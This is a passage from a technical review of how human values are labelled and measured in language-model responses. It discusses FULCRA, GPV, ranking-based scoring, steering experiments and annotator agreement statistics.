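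Ranking was more stable than rating. The share of items whose sign depended on the judge fell from 48% to 29%, and the average effect of rewording the prompt fell from 3.6 points to 2.3. The rankings also matched existing human labels on 84.2% of pairs, against 77.4% for ratings. In a separate test with 25 people, the database scores were 1.4 points away from human ratings on average, while direct ratings by four models were 2.1 to 4.2 points away. Even so, sign changes on 29% of items are a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward support and penalise opposition.

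The scores are also relative to the texts in the database. A score of zero means that a text is average for that value, not that it is unrelated to it. The judges were to rank unrelated texts above opposing ones, so unrelated texts should end up near the middle of a balanced collection, but a different mix of texts would move the zero point. Kim and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across values, because they fitted each value separately. A response that scores +6 on both power and security does not necessarily support the two equally. This weakens the case for combining such scores in a value vector, where the balance among values matters.

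Ranking also takes a lot of computation. Building the database took about 300,000 comparisons per value, and scoring each new response takes three model calls per value. Scoring FULCRA's 20,000 responses on ten values would take 600,000 calls, five times as many as FULCRA's own procedure.

A separate part of the system, HIVES, is an embedding model that represents what a text's values are about. It turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. Seven models first voted on where each training text belonged in its theory's hierarchy (for example, self-transcendence, then benevolence, then caring) and on whether it supported or opposed the value. Training then moved texts closer together if they shared a branch and were both supportive or both opposed, and moved the others apart. A second stage connected the four theories through 274 common situations, such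 as telling a lie to protect someone's feelings.

HIVES measures how relevant a text is to a value, and the ranking measures how strongly the text supports it. Kim and colleagues combined the two to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups from survey answers. When they put the profiles into prompts, three models predicted the groups' most common answers with 56–59% accuracy, up from 51–57% when the prompt named only the group.

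### What graded scores reveal about steering

With a graded scale, researchers can check whether a model's answers shift as far as they ask. Kim and colleagues put 500 questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each prompt assigned the model a character who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected a particular value. They measured the prompt's effect by subtracting the score of the model's ordinary answer from the score of its answer in character.

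Models differed widely in how far they moved. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 moved least, especially away from benevolence and universalism. One prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them and must choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury. Claude declined to play this person, and Phi-4 proposed splitting the money.

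Some values also moved more easily than others. Prompts could raise hedonism but hardly lower it. Security mostly went down, because ordinary answers already scored high on it. Conformity barely moved, which seems partly due to the wording of the prompt. On one set of questions, a prompt to reject conformity left its average score at 4.7, whereas a prompt to reject its two components, conformity to rules and conformity toward other people, lowered it to −1.7. Concrete goals may be easier for models to act on than broad ones, much as Yao and colleagues found value items easier to recognise than basic values. Humility, however, fell further when the prompt named it directly.

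When a prompt combined two similar values, their effects roughly added up. Opposed values interfered with each other, and a prompt to reject both conformity and hedonism often lowered one sharply while the other barely fell or even rose. When a prompt set five values, the one marked as strongly valued largely determined the outcome, and the rejected values moved toward neutral without becoming negative. Strong support for universalism could lower conformity even when the prompt asked for slightly more conformity. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will follow each setting in a list of values.

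### Measuring values in free text

Someone's writing may reveal values that no questionnaire asked about. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, take free text of any length and produce a score for each value. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the text into "perceptions", short statements that make sense on their own and show what the author cares about.
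2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task, estimates whether each perception is relevant to a value and how likely it is to support or oppose it.
3. If the perception is relevant and takes a side, its score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Otherwise it has no score for that value.
4. The score for the whole text, or for its author, is the average over the perceptions that have one.

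In one example, a schoolchild writes about handing some found money to a police officer and wanting to do well in the next exam. Handing over the money supports benevolence, and wanting to do well supports achievement and self-direction. An older method, which counts words from a dictionary of values, linked "money" to power and "goal" to self-direction, although the goal was a classmate's.

GPV would work quite well on the advice to stay home for the winter break. It would treat the remarks about the parents and the rent as separate perceptions, so a reader could see where the benevolence and power scores came from. GPV also distinguishes "no score" from zero, which FULCRA's vector does not. But support for a value and opposition to it can still cancel out in the average, as they could when FULCRA's items are combined.

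ValueLlama classified relevance correctly for 90.0% of test items and direction for 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The items came from psychological questionnaires, which state values plainly. Of the 200 items, 146 were supportive, so a model that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on direction.

Ye and colleagues also compared GPV with questionnaires on 17 language models. When the models filled in questionnaires, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively with one another, including values that should conflict. Some models apparently agree with whatever they read. ValueBench, which turns questionnaire items into open questions, had the same problem. With GPV, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts. For four pairs of values from different theories that should correlate,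 such as individualism and self-direction, the average correlation was 0.57 with GPV, 0.21 with questionnaires and −0.01 with ValueBench.

Part of this success may be circular. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values relate to one another and uses that knowledge when it scores a text. If so, its scores could reproduce the circle of values even if the models' answers show it only faintly. On 791 blogs by human authors, GPV's scores for the four higher-order groups had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 with the dictionary method's scores for the same groups. Ye and colleagues count this as support because the correlations are positive, but one method explains less than 1% of the variation in the other.

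They then tried to predict which models were safer. Predictions from GPV's value scores were 85.6% accurate, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for questionnaires. However, GPV had a considerable advantage because it had scored the models' answers to prompts from the safety dataset underlying the target benchmark. The result does support measuring a model's values in the setting where they matter, since a model may express different values elsewhere.

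### Writing texts to a chosen value

All these methods identify values in an existing text, but a model can also start with a value and write a text to express it. *EAVIT* (2025), a method for identifying values in text, includes a prompt with the definitions of some values and an instruction to write a text that appeals to them, with an explanation. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) uses prompts to generate texts that show a value, such as achievement, through characters' actions, dialogue and decisions, and then to generate a negative counterpart to each text.

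Texts written to order are attractive mainly because they save the cost of labelling, since the value named in the request serves as the label. They also make it easy to balance the dataset, because a model can write 1,000 texts for each value on demand. At the rate Obi and colleagues found in their hand-labelled sample, a developer would have to read about 32,000 existing texts to find 1,000 about justice and rights. If the texts are written in pairs that describe the same situation, and only one of each pair expresses the value, the evaluator is also less likely to learn the topic instead of the value.

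But texts written this way tend to state their values openly. The achievement prompt, for instance, specifies texts that stress "the importance of striving for success". *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) points out that signs of a value in ordinary writing are often subtle or implicit, and may become clear only from context. An evaluator trained on openly stated values could learn to look for words like "success" and miss a reply that subtly steers someone toward the more prestigious job. Quality checks can make this worse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who generate pairs of responses to dilemmas, keep only those in which each side unambiguously expresses its value. This produces clean training data but removes the hard cases.

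The request may also describe the model's text poorly. A story written to support achievement can easily support power as well, but the prompt specified only achievement, so the other nine entries in the vector are unknown rather than zero. Sometimes the model doesn't write what the prompt requested. Phi-4's offer to split the money, for example, would have entered such a dataset as rejecting benevolence. Since the models in that experiment followed negative instructions less reliably than positive ones, labels marking opposition to a value probably need the most checking.

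The table compares these forms of label.

| Label | Scale | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category per text (Obi and colleagues) | Seven categories, no sign | 6,501 hand labels, then a small classifier | Mostly reflects the topic of the request |
| Direct rating | −10 to +10 | One model rating per value | Sign and size depend on the model |
| Ranking against anchors (Kim and colleagues) | −10 to +10, separately for each value | A large database, then three model calls per value | Scores are not comparable across values |
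| Average over perceptions (Ye and colleagues) | −1 to +1, or no score | One model to split the text, a smaller one to score each part | Support and opposition can cancel out |
| Text written to order | Requested value present or absent | One generated text per label | Values are too obvious, and others go unlabelled |

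## How far annotators and models agree on value labels

All of these labels depend on how a person or a model reads the text. If two careful readers often label the same response differently, a model trained on the labels will learn one reader's habits, or an average that matches neither. Disagreement has three main causes, which need different remedies.

Annotators may label the earlier advice to stay home for the whole winter break, which mentions both the family's hopes and the rent, differently for three reasons. One who skims it may miss the rent and leave out power, a careless error that closer reading or more annotators will fix. Two careful annotators may both notice that the advice defers to the parents, but one labels this conformity and the other tradition. They need better definitions or broader categories because the boundary between these neighbouring values is unclear. Annotators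 may also interpret the text itself differently. If one reads the remark about the family's hopes as affection and the other reads it as emotional pressure, they will disagree about whether the response supports benevolence at all. More annotators would show how common each reading is, but not which one is correct.

These causes should leave different patterns in the data. Careless errors should be scattered across all ten values and change when the same person labels the text again. Unclear boundaries should lead annotators to confuse neighbouring values on the value circle. If people read texts differently, their labels should be partly predictable from who they are.

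### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of labels that match, but it can be misleading when a value is rare. Suppose two annotators each decide whether 100 responses support tradition. Each says yes to ten, and five of those are the same responses. They both say no to 85, so they agree on 90 responses in total. However, two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the responses would agree on about 82%: both would say yes to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

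κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators each find security in half of 100 responses and agree on 90, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. Most entries in a value vector are zeros, so chance agreement is high and raw percentage agreement tends to make value labels look more reliable than they are.

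### How reliable are FULCRA's labels?

To check their labels, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators each label 200 responses from scratch. GPT-4's labels were up to 90% consistent when it repeated the same prompt and about 75% consistent across different prompts. The second figure was comparable to or higher than the consistency among the human annotators. In the preprint, Yao and colleagues gave separate figures for the two levels of label, about 0.65 for value items and 0.72 for basic values. Grouping the items into basic values therefore removes some disagreement, presumably because GPT-4 often selects different items from the same basic value when the prompt changes.

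Even annotators with postgraduate training and a course on Schwartz's theory disagreed on roughly a quarter or more of the labels. Yao and colleagues don't correct for chance or say whether the percentages include the zeros. If the zeros are included, 75% agreement is not especially high.

The annotators then reviewed GPT-4's combined labels for the same responses. When the labels from the five prompts largely matched (θ below 0.8), all three annotators accepted more than 85% of the combined labels. When they differed more, all three accepted 75%. The disagreement score therefore helps to find weaker labels, but with a gap of about ten points, it still sends many good labels to review and misses many bad ones.

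All three annotators rejected about 8% of the low-disagreement labels, and at least one accepted each of the other 92%. Fewer than 15% of these labels lacked unanimous support, so all three annotators rejected more than half of the labels that any of them rejected. Carelessness or an unclear boundary would have split them more often. Unanimous rejection suggests that GPT-4 misread some responses in the same way under every prompt. Labels like these receive no human review in the full dataset, so the mistakes stay in.

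The acceptance rates may also be too high, because the annotators could see GPT-4's labels when they judged them. Yao and colleagues report that showing annotators these labels "notably improves the consistency among humans". The labels may have reduced careless errors by drawing attention to values the annotators had overlooked, but the annotators may also have anchored on GPT-4's answers. Adding some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the annotators accepted would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know how often GPT-4's labels matched those the annotators made from scratch, which Yao and colleagues do not report, although they collected both sets.

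### What the evaluator's 87% means

GPT-4 and human reviewers are too slow and expensive to label every response during training, so a smaller model has to predict the labels. Yao and colleagues built this value evaluator by fine-tuning DeBERTa-Large, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, on Alpaca's responses to the BeaverTails questions. It predicted 87.0% of the labels correctly. Accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 88.0% on responses from three other models, and was 85.4% on questions from another benchmark, DecodingTrust.

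At 87% accuracy per value, a vector of ten values has 1.3 wrong entries on average. If errors on different values were independent, only about 24% of vectors would be entirely correct. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together in difficult responses.

The overall figure also doesn't show the large differences between values. The table compares DeBERTa-Large with OPT-1.3B, a weaker model that Yao and colleagues trained for the same task.

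| Basic value | DeBERTa-Large | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 82.8% | 68.9% |
| Stimulation | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| Hedonism | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Achievement | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| Power | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Security | 77.5% | 56.9% |
| Conformity | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| Tradition | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Benevolence | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Universalism | 91.2% | 56.4% |

Both models do very well on stimulation, hedonism and tradition, probably because these values rarely appear in the data. According to Yao and colleagues, security, conformity, benevolence and achievement are common in responses to adversarial questions, while hedonism and stimulation are less common. If only four responses in 100 touched on hedonism, a program that always answered 0 would be 96% accurate without ever recognising it. OPT-1.3B is poor at recognising security, so its 95.1% on hedonism is probably due in large part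 to hedonism's rarity. DeBERTa-Large's 95.8% is hardly better and may reflect little more skill. DeBERTa-Large's score on universalism is more impressive, because OPT-1.3B scores only 56.4% on that value.

DeBERTa-Large averages 78.4% accuracy on the four common values and 92.7% on the other six. The common values matter most in this dataset because safe responses typically support security, conformity and benevolence, while unsafe ones oppose them. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, but a developer would learn more from kappa for each value, or from the share of responses expressing hedonism that the evaluator detects.

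They tested two versions of DeBERTa-Large as the evaluator. One predicted a number for each value, and the other chose among the three labels. They kept the first because its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.0% against 86.8%. But it was considerably less accurate on benevolence, its weakest value, at 71.1% against 75.8%.

All these figures measure agreement with FULCRA's own labels. If GPT-4 consistently mislabels some kind of response, an evaluator that learns the same error will score higher for it.

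### Confusion between neighbouring values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* offers the best evidence about unclear boundaries between values. Twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts using a guide with definitions and examples. Two annotators independently chose the main value in each text and agreed 62.4% of the time. With ten values, they would agree by chance about 10% of the time, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.582.

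Agreement on ordinary text would probably be lower, because the study kept only texts for which two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, had chosen the same main value. They did so for 14,516 of 43,165 texts, about a third. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4.1-mini could answer that a text expressed no value, but even without those cases the models agreed only about 41% of the time.

Both annotators confirmed the value that the two models had chosen in 611 of the final texts, and only one did in 339. The annotators agreed with each other on a different value in only 13. They would have done so more often if the models had made many obvious mistakes. Requiring two different models to agree may have removed many of the consistent misreadings that seem to remain in FULCRA.

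The study then had 20 other model runs rank three values for each text without seeing definitions. On average, their first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of the texts, and the reference label was among their three choices for 89.2%. Individual human judgements matched the reference 78.1% of the time. Gemma-4-26B matched it 85.9% of the time, but this does not prove that it identifies values better than people do, because other models chose the reference labels and Gemma may share their labelling tendencies.

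About half of the models' errors (50.9%) fell on a value next to the correct one on the circle. To estimate how many would do so by chance, the researchers reshuffled each model's wrong answers, keeping fixed how often it erred on each value and how often it wrongly gave each label. Only 24.4% of the reshuffled errors fell on a neighbour. Opposite values accounted for 6.4% of the models' errors, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. When a model confused neighbours, the correct value was usually its second or third choice (87.5% of such errors). Careless mistakes would be less concentrated around the correct value.

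However, an unclear boundary should cause confusion in both directions, and several of these errors went mostly one way:

| Correct value | Value chosen instead | Frequency | Frequency of the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Only the boundary between stimulation and hedonism looks blurred. In the other cases, models seem to replace one value with another that is easier to recognise. They label concern for everyone as kindness between individuals, and respect for a rule as the safety it brings. Models also often mislabelled security as power, treating protective control as domination. The phone tracker in FULCRA's prompt raises the same difficulty.

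Ambiguous texts explain only a small part of the models' errors. Limiting the evaluation to the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the reference label raised the models' average accuracy only from 68.3% to 70.6%. The mistakes also varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B usually mistook hedonism for stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B usually did the opposite.

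Confusing neighbouring values can matter even though their motives are similar, because some neighbours, such as power and security or tradition and benevolence, belong to different higher-order groups. Of all the errors, 55.5% crossed from one group to another. Taken together, the models' answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Because the errors lean in one direction, averaging thousands of these labels would give a developer a precise but biased picture of a model's values.

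### Readers who see different values

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) set a harder task than the Russian study, which asked only for the main value in a clear text. They asked 1,079 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. Participants first practised on four posts that clearly expressed particular values, then had to pass a short test. The study covered 5,211 posts. Each participant rated 30, and a typical post had six raters.

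Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two people rank the 19 values for a post. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between two raters was 0.201. When the researchers compared each rater with the average of the others, it rose to 0.260. This suggests that people share some understanding of the posts, but that much of each person's ratings reflects something else.

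Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is harsh. Suppose one person finds only caring in a post and another finds only tolerance. They agree that 17 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If both find no values, the correlation is undefined, so the analysis leaves out a case of perfect agreement. The figure of 0.201 is therefore best compared with other correlations from the same study, and doesn't mean that people agree only a fifth of the time.

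Some of the disagreement is clearly about interpretation. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters found concern for equality and none found tradition, but they differed on humility. Some thought the post strongly encouraged readers to be humble in their assumptions about other people, while others saw little of this. The raters weren't being careless or mistaking one value for a neighbouring one, since they all agreed that the post expressed equality, whether or not they also saw humility in it.

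For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value also predicted how likely they were to find it in a post. These included achievement, both kinds of power (over people and over resources) and both kinds of security. If a company recruits annotators who mostly care about achievement, achievement will probably appear more often in its labels, even if the annotators all follow the same guide.

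Individual ratings differed most from the average for humility, caring and dependability, by 1.5 to 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, and least for personal security, by 0.4. Rare values show more agreement on this measure too, because everyone rates them 0 most of the time. But caring and dependability together make up benevolence, which was also the hardest value for FULCRA's evaluator. Nearly any helpful reply could count as caring, so readers have to decide how much care warrants a label.

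If readers differ systematically, learning about a person should improve predictions of that person's labels. Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 extra questions, each about how strongly a particular post expressed a particular value. They chose the questions that had best revealed differences between people in an earlier study. The following table shows how closely the predictions matched individual ratings.

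| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no additional training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o adjusted for the individual | 0.334 |

The improvement from 0.294 to 0.334 is modest, but careless errors alone could not produce it, since a person's random mistakes on one set of posts would not help predict their ratings of another. Some of the improvement may come from habits, such as giving high ratings to everything, rather than from differences in interpretation. The personal model still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and how much of that is noise can't be determined from the study.

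### Why matching the consensus is not enough

Untrained GPT-4o agreed with individuals less than they agreed with one another. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came closer to the human consensus than individual annotators did. The researchers gave it definitions and two worked examples, then compared its ratings with the average human rating on about 4,500 posts. The model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators measured against the average of the others. The ordinary average errors were closer, at 0.95 and 1.07, and the model did worse than people on stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

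Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used human ratings from Epstein and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence about how people read posts. The results differ mainly because the studies measured agreement differently. Epstein and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the values in the same order as a particular person, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far the model's scores were from an average rating. Most values are absent from most posts, so a model can stay close to the average by giving many low scores.

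An average is also easier to match than one person's rating. Suppose four people rate a post for humility, and two give it 6 while two give it 0. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 has an error of zero. Each person is compared with the average of the other three, which is 2 for those who answered 6 and 4 for those who answered 0, so every person has an error of 4. The model appears more accurate than all four annotators, even though none of them would answer 3. The comparison favours predictions in the middle, even if the post has two reasonable interpretations and no one holds a view in between.

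The consensus also doesn't establish whose reading is right, because a different group of raters could produce a different average. Someone from a religious community might recognise an appeal to tradition that most raters miss. A model that agreed with the majority would then score better than the person who understood the post best. The typical reading may be a sensible target for a product that serves the general public, but choosing it means deciding whose interpretation counts.

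Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also ran a more practical test, using GPT-4o's labels to reorder people's own feeds by a value each person held strongly. They then asked which of two feeds, the reordered one or the person's usual one, contained more of that value. The 141 participants chose the reordered feed in 76.1% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100% for protecting nature to 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others. So the labels for most values capture something users recognise. But each feed contained only the top 20 of roughly 270 posts, and labels can be accurate for the strongest examples of caring but unreliable for the many posts that express a little of it.

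Both people and models also disagree about how much evidence a value label requires. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected short morals that people and models had written for the same 14 stories in 14 languages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. They gave the same yes-or-no answer 85.3% of the time and largely agreed about which values were most common. But GPT-4o assigned no value at all to 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini assigned none to only 4.8%. Gemini evidently assigned values on much less evidence. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to Gemini for labelling could therefore see another model's measured support for security rise even if that model's responses had not changed.

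Both labellers found values more often in morals written by models than in those written by people. GPT-4o found no value in only 2.6% of the model-written morals, and Gemini in only 0.1%. This may help FULCRA, whose responses all come from models, but a labeller's accuracy on those responses may not carry over to human writing. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini resembled the average human moral more closely than two human morals resembled each other, but they varied much less between languages than human morals did. A model can therefore be close to the average reader without reproducing the variety of human interpretations.

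### Are preference judgements more reliable?

Preference judgements are not especially consistent either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with hh-rlhf's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In the more recent *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own earlier choices only 68% of the time.

After correcting for chance, these figures represent weaker agreement than the 62.4% on the Russian texts. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time if they had two responses to choose from, but only about a tenth of the time if they had ten values. If we ignore ties and assume that each response is equally likely to win, kappa is about 0.26 for hh-rlhf and 0.46 for Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, compared with 0.58 for the main value in the Russian texts.

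That comparison favours value labels too much. The Russian texts were clear examples on which two models had already agreed, whereas preference datasets contain many pairs of responses that are almost equally good. The annotators also differed. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers partly for agreement with the researchers, and the hh-rlhf figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers rather than among crowdworkers. FULCRA's acceptance rates are even less comparable, because its annotators saw a proposed label and judged whether to accept it. Kappa also depends on how many options annotators have and how often they use each one.

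Two people can interpret the advice to the student in the same way and still disagree about whether she should stay home, because one cares more about family and the other about independence. To label the advice, they only have to judge which values it supports, which should make agreement more likely. This may hold when a text is clear and people have to name only its main value, but they disagreed widely about what ordinary posts expressed when they had 19 values to rate.

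## What a value vector shows about a response and what it leaves out

If every label in FULCRA were correct, a developer could see which values each response supports or opposes, but she might still not know whether the response is good or why the model gave it.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of value labels with two responses to a user who asks how much hitmen cost. One response, which warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and offers advice in case the user is in danger, is labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The other, which quotes a price range, is labelled +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. These labels suggest why the warning is better, since quoting prices disregards the law and puts someone in danger. But the second response is labelled 0 for benevolence and universalism, although it could help someone arrange a murder.

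### Safe and unsafe responses on a map

To see how values relate to safety, the researchers plotted 500 labelled responses with t-SNE, a method that places the ten-dimensional vectors on a flat page and aims to keep close neighbours together. Safe and unsafe responses occupied clearly separate regions and differed in their support for security, conformity, benevolence and universalism.

Responses with the same type of risk also clustered together. The researchers correlated each value with each risk and found that illegal activity was linked to security, and bias and toxicity to universalism. A developer who sees −1 for universalism can therefore guess that the response expresses prejudice rather than, say, helps someone steal. The score is more informative than an "unsafe" label, although a dataset that records the type of risk would show this directly.

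The map shows that the labels are sensible, but not that values explain safety any better than a list of risks does. t-SNE keeps neighbours together well, but the width of the gaps between clusters means little, so a clean gap on the map can exaggerate the real separation. Yao and colleagues do not report how often a response could be correctly identified as safe from its vector alone. The result also follows partly from the definitions. Security includes safety, so judging that a response opposes security is often nearly the same as judging it unsafe.

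### Why Llama 2 outscored GPT-4

The researchers then used their value evaluator to compare models' answers to more than 1,500 adversarial questions from BeaverTails, averaging the value vectors for each model. For comparison, they scored the same answers with a reward model trained on BeaverTails' safety preferences.

Llama-2-7B, a small open model, had a higher safety score than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it also scored higher on security, conformity and benevolence. The researchers read the answers and found that the GPT models mostly just refused, while Llama 2 pointed out the danger and suggested legal alternatives.

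The value scores broke the difference down into parts, which a single safety score cannot do. But the same difference had already appeared in the preference-trained reward model's scores, and the researchers learned the reason for it by reading the answers. Someone who saw only the averages would probably have concluded that GPT-4 was more willing to help with crimes. A curt refusal expresses few values, so it scores lower than a refusal with an explanation, even if both are equally safe. The explanation may well be better for the user, but a model trained to raise these scores could learn to lecture.

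Support and opposition can cancel out across a model's answers, as they can within a single answer. A model that supports security in half its answers and never opposes it averages 0.5. A model that supports security in three-quarters of its answers and opposes it in the rest has the same average, even though a quarter of its answers are dangerous. Reporting the shares of −1, 0 and +1 for each value would distinguish the two models.

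### A risk that was not on the list

Yao and colleagues argue that basic values can reveal risks that no one has listed yet. Their example is workplace manipulation, which the safety benchmarks they cite do not include. A user writes that their boss wants them to work extra at the weekend to catch up with the team, and adds that they will work hard. The model calls this commendable and offers efficiency tips. The response's label is +1 for achievement and −1 for self-direction and security, which suggests that the response encourages the user to sacrifice their freedom and wellbeing for success at work.

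This is the only example, and the researchers already knew which risk they were looking for when they chose it. The label also depends on how they interpreted the situation, and another reader might see a friendly reply to someone who is happy to help out. The same vector could also describe harmless advice. If a boxing coach told a beginner to follow the training plan exactly and put up with the bruises, that response could also support achievement and oppose both self-direction and security, which includes good health as a value item.

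A better test would remove every example of one known group of risks from the evaluator's training data, then measure how many of the removed examples the evaluator flags and how many harmless responses it flags by mistake. Researchers could choose the group from the 14 listed in the paper's instructions for judging harmlessness, which include animal abuse and financial crime.

### Three values that move together

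A vector of ten numbers can hold more information than a single score only if the numbers vary separately. Yao and colleagues give three examples of a model's answers before and after training with BaseAlign, along with the evaluator's scores for four values.

| Request | Answer | Security | Conformity | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging an injury for an insurance scam | Before: suggests ways to do it | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
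| | After: refuses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Stealing from an employer before quitting | Before: encourages it | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| | After: advises against it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Poisoning a cat | Before: recommends a poison | −0.89 | −0.98 | −0.89 | −0.99 |
| | After: suggests humane traps | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In five of the six answers, security, conformity and benevolence have the same sign and are all close to −1 or +1. The exception is the answer about humane traps, which has a security score of only 0.21. In the other five, a reader could guess two of these scores from the third, so the three together add little to a label of "safe" or "unsafe". Universalism adds some information because it stays near zero for the two crimes but moves sharply for the cat, presumably because it includes the protection of nature.

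Six answers are too few to settle the matter, especially since the researchers chose them to show a dramatic improvement. The evaluator may also link the three values more closely than the labels do. In the hitman example, the price list is labelled as opposing conformity and security but gets 0 for benevolence. Anyone with the dataset could measure the overlap by calculating the correlations among the ten values across all 20,000 responses.

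The overlap is probably greatest for adversarial questions, where a refusal tends to support several social values at once. In the student's question about her winter break, by contrast, both pieces of advice are safe, and the vectors show that they disagree about family, independence and excitement. Value labels are likely to be most informative when people could reasonably accept either answer.

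### Two answers with the same vector

The first answer about the cat recommends a "cat-specific rodenticide", but a rodenticide is a poison for rodents, and the answer's value scores do not reflect this mistake. The error hardly matters here, because the answer should not have recommended any poison. In ordinary use, accuracy may matter more than anything the vector records.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. One answer tells them to hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes. Another, just as kind and confident, tells them to spread butter on it, which is a folk remedy that can make the injury worse. Both answers try to protect the user's health and to be helpful, so both support security and benevolence. In the order of the value circle, each has the vector

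(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, +1, 0)

An annotator who knows some first aid would choose the water, so a preference judgement would rank the answers correctly. But the two answers have the same value vector, so any score calculated from the vector alone will be equal for both, even if the target changes.

FULCRA uses GPT-4 to identify the values that guide a response, without instructing it to check facts. A well-meant mistake can have the same values behind it as the right answer, so the labels may not record the mistake. A careful annotator might still mark the butter answer as opposing "be intellectual", an item under achievement, because the prompt defines it as being knowledgeable and thinking logically and critically.

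Achievement would be a poor substitute for accuracy. Yao and colleagues find that responses support achievement even more than they support the social values, and attribute this to the model completing its tasks successfully. The list of hitmen's prices gets +1 for achievement. Apparently an answer can earn this score by doing what the user asked, whether or not the content is correct.

Several other qualities of a good answer have the same problem. The table lists the closest value items and the reasons they fit poorly.

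| Quality | Closest value items | Why they are a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | honest, intellectual | FULCRA defines honesty as being genuine and sincere, which allows for sincere mistakes |
| Completeness | helpful, capable | An answer can aim to help and still leave out an important step |
| Clarity | capable | The item covers competence in general and shares an entry with ambition and success |
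| Epistemic care (being only as confident as the evidence allows) | intellectual, humble | Critical thinking counts toward achievement and modesty toward conformity, so neither entry measures it |

Yao and colleagues used some of these qualities in their own evaluation. When they had GPT-4 judge how helpful their trained models were, the instructions listed nine factors, including accurate information, clarity, completeness and reliable sources. The list also included politeness and creativity, which do have corresponding value items.

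Preference judgements capture these qualities imperfectly. An annotator who has never treated a burn might choose the answer that recommends butter because it is better written. But if enough annotators notice a mistake, the reward model may learn to penalise it.

### What assistants express in practice

How much the missing qualities matter depends on how often they shape an assistant's answers. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*. They took 700,000 conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in February 2025 and removed those in which Claude's answers relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values expressed in the assistant's responses, without choosing from a fixed list. Human reviewers who checked a sample judged the results accurate 98.8% of the time.

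The researchers found 3,307 different values. The five most common were:

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

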